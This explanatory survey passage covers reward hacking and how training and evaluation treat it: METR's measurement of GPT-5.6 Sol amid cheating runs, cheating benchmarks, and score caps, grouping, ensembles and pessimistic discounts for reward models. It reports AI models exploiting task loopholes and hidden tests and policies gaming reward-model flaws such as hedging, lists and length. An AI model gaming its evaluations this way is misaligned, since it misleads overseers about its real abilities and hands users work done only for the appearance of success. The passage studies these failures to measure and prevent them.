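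Discarding runs makes the estimate less precise. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the strongest models. With the cheating runs discarded, Sol's confidence interval extends from a fifth of the estimate to 160 times the estimate. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

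METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Two are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR called results from this set of tasks unreliable. The third, 11.3 hours, counts cheating as failure. It is below that limit and has the narrowest interval, but the interval doesn't include the doubt about whether cheating should count that way, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. The figure also depends on how many cheating runs the reviewers caught, because any they missed still count as successes.

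The choice of curve also adds some doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time a human needs rises from 2 minutes to 30, but beyond that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of that time. A tenfold increase in a time horizon can therefore be a large or small advance, depending on where it starts.

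METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should help METR measure long time horizons, but longer tasks can also contain exploitable bugs, and METR still has to decide how to score a run in which a model exploits one.

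### What the number is meant to measure

Counting cheating as failure is right if the horizon is meant to describe work that the model completes as asked. Someone who asks for a working program has no use for code written only to pass hidden tests that the model found. The 11.3-hour figure is then a rough estimate of the right thing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. The comparison is fair in that METR's standard method treats cheating by every model the same way.

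But METR says that its testing of Sol focused on capability, because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. For that purpose, counting cheating as failure is harder to defend. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. If two models are equally capable, the one that cheats more gets a shorter horizon, so the horizon partly reflects the model's inclination to cheat. Underestimating a model's capability is also a worse mistake than overestimating it when judging whether the model is dangerous.

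Discarding the runs in which the model cheated neither credits nor penalizes it for cheating, but it assumes that honest attempts in those runs would have gone about as well as the honest attempts that remain. That is reasonable if the model cheats whenever it happens to find a loophole. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have failed the discarded runs, and the remaining runs make it look too capable. If the model cheated in every run on a task, there are no honest attempts to compare with.

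Another discard that isn't neutral affects METR's human times. For most tasks, METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. Presumably some people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the successes alone make a task look shorter than it is. (METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers know less about a task than professionals who do similar work every day.) But the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis. The discard therefore matters much more for estimating how long a task a model can handle than for estimating how fast models are improving.

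Running the affected tasks again with the loopholes closed would measure honest ability better than any treatment of the old runs, because it would supply the missing data. Clearer instructions might also help. METR believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often models cheat, and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage cheating effectively.

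In the meantime, METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge Sol. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. Using other evidence is sensible when one measurement fails, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidentiality, and that it changed no conclusions because of it.

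The case for counting cheating as success is weaker, because the horizon measures tasks by how long people take to do them properly. If a model finds the answer to a sixteen-hour task in a hidden file, the sixteen hours describe the work it avoided, not the difficulty of finding the file. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) observes that the result doesn't establish that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work. One could argue that a test of danger should credit whatever works, since a dangerous system wouldn't keep to the rules either, but the result isn't a sound measure of Sol's skill at cheating.

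Benchmarks can measure cheating directly. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, IT Brew reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. On a similar test with 25 scenarios, run by the startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Opus 5.5 cheats nearly three times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, so neither rate measures how often it cheats in general.

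## Capping and coarsening scores

METR's reviewers could decide run by run which successes were cheating. Nobody can review every output that way during training, so developers often apply one rule to all scores without deciding which are wrong. They can cap the scores, or coarsen them by merging scores that are too close together for the evaluator to tell the answers apart.

### Hard caps and soft caps

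A hard cap, or clip, replaces a score r with min(r, L), where L is the limit, so points above L earn nothing. A soft cap makes extra points worth less and less instead. Two soft caps for language models start from the lead d = r − r_ref, where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

log-sigmoid: ln σ(d)

Preference As Reward: σ(d), averaged over one or more reference answers

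Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is the Bradley–Terry probability that a grader prefers the answer to the reference.

| Lead over the reference | Hard cap at 2 | Log-sigmoid | Preference As Reward (one reference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

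The soft caps treat very good answers in much the same way but differ on bad ones. An answer whose score rises from −4 to −2 gains 1.89 points under the log-sigmoid, nearly the full 2, but only 0.10 under Preference As Reward, which has a floor as well as a ceiling. With three references that score 1, 2 and 4, Preference As Reward turns a score of 3 into 0.63, a score of 6 into 0.95, and a score of 60 into almost exactly 1.

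### The log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. They call an answer good if a grader would prefer it to the reference. The ideal policy is the starting model conditioned on its answer being good. By Bayes' rule, it gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times the probability that the answer is good. Training with a KL penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(score/β). At β = 1 the two match if the score is the logarithm of the probability of being good, which under the Bradley–Terry model is ln σ(d). Changing β only strengthens or weakens the preference for good answers.

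Suppose graders would prefer answer X to the reference 99% of the time and answer Y 99.9% of the time. Y's raw score is 2.3 points higher, so at β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the starting model's ratio of Y's probability to X's by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.1, the two factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably, so the larger change from training on raw scores would mostly reflect noise.

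The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and two reward models of 220 million parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Wang and colleagues trained some policies on raw scores and others on transformed scores, at several strengths of the KL penalty. They compared each policy with the starting model, using a larger reward model and a prompted version of PaLM 2 as evaluators. The policies trained on transformed scores did better under both evaluators at every KL divergence. Those trained on raw scores also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a doctor or lawyer.

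Comparing policies at equal divergence matters because a soft cap could otherwise look better just by changing the policy less. However, the larger reward model learned from the same human comparisons as the small ones, so it may share their biases.

Centering alone made no difference. The log-sigmoid without centering did worse than raw scores, which makes sense because it uses zero as the reference for every prompt, even though scores on different prompts aren't comparable.

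A soft cap also helps when developers add up the scores of several evaluators. Suppose answer X beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while answer Y beats it 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw totals are equal, at 4.39 points each, because Y's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The log-sigmoid totals favour X by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so if the two judgments are independent, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in both respects.

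### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed Preference As Reward and compared it with seven other methods. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second model, the critic, learns to predict the reward and supplies the baseline. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then judged the trained models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark against the starting model's. The table gives the results for the methods that transform scores.

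| Treatment of scores | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Left alone | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
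| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The policy trained on raw scores had collapsed. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote of "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". But these win rates were measured at the end of one pass through the data, so they show how far each run had decayed, not how good it was at its best. Fu and colleagues concede that Preference As Reward hardly improves the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that it gives developers a longer period in which they can stop training and still have a good policy. In a second pass through the data, the min–max method's win rate declined while Preference As Reward's held up.

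Plain clipping failed completely here, but a fixed ceiling of 5.0 reduced reward hacking in another test. The clipping probably failed because its limit was based on a running average, which rose with the policy's scores. If the average score rises from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the ceiling rises from 1 to 11, so the policy can still get more reward by inflating its scores.

Min–max rescaling also has moving limits, so its success needs a different explanation. Dividing by the widest range seen so far makes every score small, which gives the KL penalty more relative weight. With a range of 20 points, a one-point lead becomes 0.05. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate on its own. Preference As Reward may therefore do better partly because its rewards are small. Their shape and centering must matter too,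 because a sigmoid without a reference has the same range and did much worse. One reference answer worked about as well as ten.

Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the critic, which has trouble learning to predict very large rewards. They prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With the γ they used, 0.999, this limit is a million, so the theorem does little to explain the improvement. A better and simpler explanation is that a final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, while the variance of a raw score has no such limit.

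Tests on other models and methods fit this account fairly well. With PPO on a second dataset, raw scores gave Gemma2-9B a win rate of zero and made Llama3.1-8B's collapse, while Preference As Reward kept Llama's above 60%. Preference As Reward made little difference for Qwen3-4B. The effects were smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with Preference As Reward. Qwen3-4B ended slightly higher with raw scores, at about 84% compared with 81%.

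GPT-5-nano judged these runs, and two of the researchers checked its judgments on 200 comparisons. They agreed with it about 75% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

### The order stays the same

In the four-answer example, no cap, hard or soft, could put the bad answer D below a better one. The log-sigmoid and Preference As Reward never reduce a difference between two scores to zero, so with a single evaluator, best-of-n selects the same answer with or without them. A hard cap, however, can create ties. If a bad answer has the highest score but four good ones also reach the cap, a system that breaks ties at random chooses the bad one a fifth of the time instead of always.

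The same limit applies to training with a KL penalty. A cap can at most make two scores equal, so at best the bad answer stays as common relative to the good one as it was before training.

A cap can still change which policy has the higher average score. Suppose one policy scores 1,000 on one answer in a hundred and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 2. The first averages 10, but a cap of 3 lowers its average to 0.03, well below the second's. This is how bounded scores prevent the failure that heavy-tailed errors make possible. The other exception occurs when several evaluators' scores are added together. A soft cap on each evaluator's scores preserves that evaluator's ranking but can change the ranking by total score, as when it broke the tie between X and Y. Wang and colleagues found that the transformed totals also improved best-of-n selection, with up to 191 answers per prompt.

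### Scores that are finer than the evaluator's judgment

A score can be misleading without being extreme. On the Wimbledon question, the reward model Skywork V1 gave equally correct answers scores that differed by as much as 18 points. Viswanathan and colleagues measure this fault with two rates, both of which count differences no larger than a tolerance ε as ties.

discriminative ability = P(score(a) > score(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

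specificity = P(|score(a) − score(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

Benchmarks in which one answer is always better than the others measure only discriminative ability. For the Wimbledon question, Viswanathan and colleagues used the seven answers given earlier and an eighth, the correct "Simona Halep", with a tolerance of 3 points. Skywork V1 separates 10 of the 12 pairs of right and wrong answers (83%), and both failures involve Robert Farah. Its specificity is only 25%. For ArmoRM, another reward model, the corresponding figures are 58% and 19%, with a tolerance suited to its narrower scale.

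Even an evaluator that ranks perfectly can have this fault. Suppose a correct answer deserves 10 points and a wrong one 0, and the evaluator adds a random error, uniform between −5 and 5. Every correct answer then outscores every wrong one, so the evaluator would get full marks on a benchmark. But two correct answers differ by 3.3 points on average and almost never tie. Counting scores within a tolerance as ties helps, but it also hides some real differences. The tolerance with the best average of the two rates, 6.7 points, gives a specificity of 89% and a discriminative ability of 78%. A single threshold at 5 points, which turns every score into a pass or a fail, raises both rates to 100%.

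GRPO amplifies small, meaningless differences in score because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good answers with scores of 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the scores are reduced to pass or fail and all four answers pass, their advantages are zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them.

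### Merging scores into groups

Nobody knows the right threshold for a real prompt, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores belong together. Their method works on an existing reward model without retraining it:

1. Score each answer, and repeat the scoring four times with a random 2% of the network's units switched off, a technique known as dropout. The spread of the results is a rough measure of the evaluator's uncertainty.
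2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores differ by less than a margin Δ, treating both scores as normally distributed.
3. Form groups in which every pair has a probability above a minimum p*.
4. Replace the scores with consecutive whole numbers, in the order of the groups' average scores.

For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 points and p* is 0.8. Suppose dropout gives each of the seven Wimbledon scores a standard deviation of 1 point. Djokovic (−1.3) and Hsieh (−8.2) then have a 99% chance of lying within 10 points of each other, while Djokovic and Cabal (−15.4) have only a 0.2% chance. The method puts Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in an upper group, and the correct answers Cabal and Farah in a lower group with the wrong answers Sock and Hingis. This removes Hsieh's 7-point deficit to Djokovic and Sock's undeserved lead over Farah, but it also removes Cabal's deserved 3.4-point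 lead over Sock.

The method doesn't protect against a single inflated score. In the four-answer example, merging A, B and C into one group below D would slightly raise D's advantage, from 1.71 to 1.73, and lower the advantage of C, the best answer, from −0.37 to −0.58.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 where a prompt can have several correct answers. For comparison, they also clipped the most extreme 20% of scores. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, in percent.

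| Reward model | Raw scores | Clipped | Grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 99.0 / 44.2 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 98.0 / 43.4 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 92.9 / 33.9 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 93.0 / 33.1 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

Grouping has the best average of the two rates for all four models, but it does worse on the benchmark's own measure, which depends mostly on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. For Skywork V1, that measure was 80.2 with raw scores, 80.4 with clipping and 69.8 with grouping. Clipping was also the best of the three for Skywork V2. The size of the gain in specificity is uncertain, because Skywork V1's specificity at the standard setting is 43.6% in an appendix on the number of dropout runs, barely above the 42.4% for raw scores.

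### Results in training

Benchmark rates matter less than what a policy learns. Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models to have a known flaw. In most training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other failed. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct or incorrect, and the winner hedged with words like "possibly". Policies trained on the raw scores first became more accurate, then less accurate. With 20% hedging pairs, one of these policies eventually answered a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly", while a policy trained on grouped scores settled on "I am a Casino."

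Clipping worked well with 10% hedging pairs but disastrously with 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suspect that at 20%, clipping reduced correctness instead of containing the hedging. To see how this can happen, suppose that correctness earns 3 points, hedging earns 1, and the cap is 4. A hedged wrong answer gets 1 point, so the policy can still gain 3 by being correct. If hedging earns 4 points instead, a hedged wrong answer already reaches the cap, and correctness adds nothing.

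In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, using the four reward models and two strengths of the KL penalty. They measured each combination on three benchmarks, for 24 comparisons in total. Grouped scores did better than raw ones by more than a standard deviation in 10 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, for example, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 45.1% with grouped scores and 20.8% with raw ones.

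Each result is an average of only three runs, so even a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, MATH accuracy fell from 51.6% with raw scores to 33.4% with grouped scores. This drop was classed as not significant only because one collapsed run raised the standard deviation to 28 points. The untrained model scored 47.2% on MATH, so much of the benefit came from preventing training from making the model worse. Grouping also slowed training by about 13%.

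### Do caps erase excellence?

A cap gives too little reward to answers that deserve very high scores. With one reference, an answer that improves from 4 to 5 points above it gains 0.011 under Preference As Reward, while one that improves from 0 to 1 gains 0.231. If both improvements are real, the policy gets about twenty times as much reward for becoming competent as for becoming excellent. GRPO restores some of the difference between high-scoring answers because it divides by the spread of the rewards. Answers that lead the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 7 points get advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, compared with −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for raw scores. This may be another reason why Preference As Reward had less effect with GRPO. If all four answers have passed a hard cap, GRPO can't restore any difference because their advantages are all zero.

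According to Viswanathan and colleagues, Razin and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model effective for training, because its scores must also vary enough for the policy to learn from them. Caps and coarsening both reduce that variance, so they should slow learning.

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance in scores helps only between answers of different quality and does harm between equally good ones. For example, if half the answers are correct, the scores from the evaluator with errors between −5 and 5 have a variance of 33.3, of which 25 comes from the difference between right and wrong answers and 8.3 from error. A pass-or-fail threshold removes only the variance from error.

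This answers the objection for tasks where quality comes in a few distinct levels, as the theory assumes. It is less convincing where quality varies gradually and the evaluator can partly tell good answers from excellent ones. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rubrics that distinguished between very good answers improved the policy, and giving those answers the same score would have lost that improvement. Viswanathan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that coarse scores could lower a policy's peak ability by slowing its learning.

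*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of such a loss. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long documents and rewarded them for quoting useful passages. One version scored each quotation on a continuous scale, and another gave 1 point if that score exceeded 0.5 and nothing otherwise. On the benchmark LongBench v2, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 with the continuous scale and 34.1 with the threshold, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.4 and 34.0. The differences are small, given that repeated tests of the same 8-billion-parameter model gave results between 35.8 and 37.8, but both favor the continuous scale.

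### Choosing the limit

An overseer should cap scores at the point where a higher score stops being evidence of higher quality, and can find that point only with trusted judgments. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's implied probability of beating the reference with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together up to a probability of about 0.8 and then diverged. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a raw score about 1.4 points above the reference's. Preference As Reward still adds up to 0.2 to the reward beyond that point, however.

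Wang and colleagues set the reference by sampling 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and estimating the 85th percentile of their scores. If the reference is too low, most answers count as good from the start and training stalls early. If it is too high, the cap becomes irrelevant, because an extra point for an answer 10 points below the reference still raises the log-sigmoid by 0.9999. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as references, because a plain refusal is already harmless enough.

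A limit therefore works better if it varies by prompt but doesn't rise with the policy's own scores. The right value also depends on the evaluator. Viswanathan and colleagues used just 13 handwritten prompts to choose their margins, which were 10 points for the Skywork models and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

### Lower caps

Very low scores can be mistaken too, and a lower cap limits the damage. The quotation reward in *LongR* shows why one might be necessary. A separate model with fixed weights measures how surprising the quoted words are, first without the question and the document and then with them, and

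reward = 1 − (surprise with document / surprise without)

If the document reduces the surprise from 4 to 1, the reward is 0.75. No quotation can earn more than 1, but the reward has no lower limit. A stock phrase with a surprise of 0.1 that rises to 1 in context would get −9. The total reward uses the average over all quotations, so two good quotations at 0.8 and this stock phrase would average −2.5, which outweighs the 2 points for a correct answer. Setting a minimum of −1 for each quotation would raise the average to 0.2.

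An extremely low score also shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages in GRPO. If four answers score 1, 0.8, 0.6 and −9, the advantages of the best and the third differ by only 0.09, because the −9 inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Setting a minimum score of −1 increases that difference to 0.5.

Yu and colleagues tested a lower cap of −1 on their larger model, and its LongBench v2 score rose from 36.2 to 37.0. That gain is well within the range they got from repeated tests of the uncapped model. The result is good evidence that the cap did no harm, but not that it helped.

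## Discounting scores the evaluator is unsure of

A discount lowers each score according to how doubtful it is, so it can rank a bad answer with a doubtful 6.0 below a good answer with a reliable 1.8. A cap cannot do this, because it treats every 6.0 alike, whether or not the evaluator's training data contained anything like the answer. Researchers call this kind of discounting "pessimism" because it treats an uncertain score as if the true value were near the bottom of its plausible range.

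The shrinkage formula partly justifies pessimism. If the evaluator's errors are larger on one kind of answer than on another, a score of 4 on the first kind can imply lower quality than a score of 2 on the second. But pessimism lowers every doubtful score, including the low ones that shrinkage would raise. This extra severity is justified because training and best-of-n both favor outputs that the evaluator overrates, so the errors that matter are mostly overestimates.

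An ordinary reward model gives no sign of how reliable its score is. The overseer has to get that information from somewhere else.

### Three rules for an ensemble

One source is disagreement. Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and doubt an answer more when their scores for it differ widely. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores:

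mean rule: the average score

minimum rule: the lowest score

variance rule: average score − λ × variance of the scores

λ sets the size of the discount. In the four-answer example, C is the best answer and D is the worst. Three evaluators score C at 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9, and D at 6.0, 2.6 and 0.4.

| Rule | C | D | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.80 | 3.00 | D |
| Minimum | 1.70 | 0.40 | C |
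| Variance, λ = 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.35 | C |

The variance of D's scores is 5.31, so the variance rule takes 2.65 points off its average. If λ were below about 0.23, the discount would be too small to stop D from winning.

In GRPO, the variance rule works almost as well here as a correct re-grade. If the evaluators all give A 1.0 and B 1.4, C's advantage is +1.24 and D's is −1.47, compared with +1.18 and −1.52 after re-grading. The overseer doesn't need a trusted judge for this, but at least some of the evaluators must detect D's faults.

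The rules also need scores with a common zero, which reward models don't naturally have. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum would always come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

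Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human graders. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human graders disagree about a quarter of the time.

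In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score about 30% above a single model's, and about 75% above it with the flipped labels. The minimum and variance rules showed no over-optimization in either version, while the mean rule did with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

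*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Errors that the evaluators share

Now suppose the three evaluators give D scores of 6.0, 5.9 and 6.1. The mean is 6.0, the minimum is 5.9, and the variance rule subtracts less than a hundredth of a point. Every rule picks D, and the close agreement makes its score look reliable.

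*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) gave early evidence that disagreement within an ensemble only weakly predicts its error. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model to judge summaries and combined them into ensembles. To measure error, they treated a reward model trained on all the human comparisons as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model.

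To test that suspicion, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different answers highest more than half the time. Combining models that differed in this way made a better ensemble. On a summarization task, best-of-n selection with the largest models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. The judge was a larger model trained on the same comparisons, so all three figures may be too high.

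Even the more varied ensembles had faults in common. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote lists in roughly half of their answers, compared with about 8% of answers in the comparison data. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in that data, yet the ensemble and three of its five members rewarded them. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this happens because ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

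### What averaging leaves for search to find

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this objection into mathematical form. Suppose that each evaluator's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, all independent of one another. With J evaluators,

variance of the average error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

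Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between evaluators, and disagreement measures only those errors. The variance rule therefore doesn't penalize the errors evaluators share, which averaging also leaves in place.

The penalty is even weaker than that suggests if errors are normally distributed and equally large on every answer, because disagreement about an answer is then unrelated to the error in its average score. Disagreement becomes informative when errors are larger on some answers than on others, or when the largest errors tend to be overestimates, as with D's 6.0.

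An overseer can't find the error that evaluators share by analyzing their scores alone. If three evaluators give D about 6, either D deserves 6 or it deserves 0.2 and all three overrate it by about 5.8. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that an overseer needs an outside measure of quality or a further assumption, such as those used to estimate judges' accuracy from their agreement.

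Search then turns the shared error into a loss. If the error in the average score has variance v and light tails, the expected overstatement of the best-scoring of K answers is at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

plus an offset that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Suppose that a single evaluator's error variance is 1 and half of it is shared. With one evaluator and 16 answers, the bound is 2.35 points. With five evaluators, v falls to 0.6, but if the overseer uses the greater safety to search 1,000 answers, the bound rises to 2.88. Even with an unlimited number of evaluators it would be 2.63. This is an upper limit, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim that real losses follow it exactly.

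They also estimated that a real ensemble of four models was worth about 1.5 independent evaluators, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between the models' errors. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the ensemble's worth above 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned evaluator, whose random mistakes look like errors that all the models share.

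In a separate audit, five evaluators scored 32 answers to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. The mean rule chose a correct answer to 12 problems, the minimum and variance rules to 13, and the best single evaluator to 9. Perfect selection would have solved 44. No rule was distinguishable from the plain mean, but the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the audit can't exclude a modest benefit from pessimism. The benefit of ensembles is clearer, since five evaluators together did better than single ones on average and overstated quality less. However, most of the 32 problems that the mean rule missed but perfect selection would have solved could not have been solved by any rule for combining these scores.

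### One formula behind the rules

A reward model could return a range of possible scores and their probabilities instead of a single number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls this a distributional reward model. An ensemble of reward models roughly approximates one by treating each member's score as equally probable. Another version, which takes less compute, is a single reward model with an added final layer that outputs a mean and a variance.

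Hahami and colleagues then ask which single number should replace the range in training. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the low scores but pays β times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The lowest total that the adversary can reach is

discounted score = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

For D's three scores at β = 1, the adversary puts 90% of the weight on the 0.4, 10% on the 2.6 and almost nothing on the 6.0. This lowers the average to 0.64, and adding the 0.75 penalty for shifting the weights gives a total of 1.39. C ranks above D because its scores are close enough together that its total is still 1.80.

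| β | Discounted score of D | Variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | −23.5 |

As β grows, the penalty for shifting probability grows too, and the formula approaches the mean rule, which gives D a score of 3.0. It approaches the minimum rule, which gives D 0.4, as β falls towards zero. The variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) keeps only the first two terms of a series for the formula, and it is exact if the possible scores follow a bell curve. D's possible scores don't follow one, so at β = 1 the variance rule gives D a lower score than any evaluator did, which no reweighting of the evaluators' scores could produce.

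On this account, the minimum suits an evaluator that might be wrong by any amount, but it ignores every score except the lowest. Hahami and colleagues think this is why the minimum did slightly worse than the mean in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The variance rule suits evaluators whose errors are roughly symmetric.

Hahami and colleagues also propose setting β to the strength of the KL penalty, so that developers no longer have to tune λ. This can give extreme results. With the penalty of 0.01 used in Coste and colleagues' experiments, λ would be 50 and D's score would fall to −262. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's β and the penalty's strength have different roles and needn't be equal, and that the formula is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. With five evaluators, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. Their paper clarifies the existing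 rules, but it has no training experiments to show that the proposed default is better. The default also doesn't remove the problem of shared errors, because evaluators that give similar wrong scores produce almost no discount.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

An overseer can also doubt a score because the answer is unusual, even if no evaluator disagrees. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies this idea to best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, curiosity gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. The paper's method, called caution, instead penalizes answers that the network predicts badly.

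The fixed target of the prediction is one of the reward model's hidden states, computed partway through processing an answer. A smaller network, the predictor, learns to reproduce it for ordinary answers, which the policy writes in response to training prompts. Nobody needs to label these answers. The predictor should be accurate on new answers of a familiar kind and inaccurate on others, so

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × (prediction error)²

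The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 512 answers to each test problem and measured how often the selected answer was correct. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512 answers, both in percent.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
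| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
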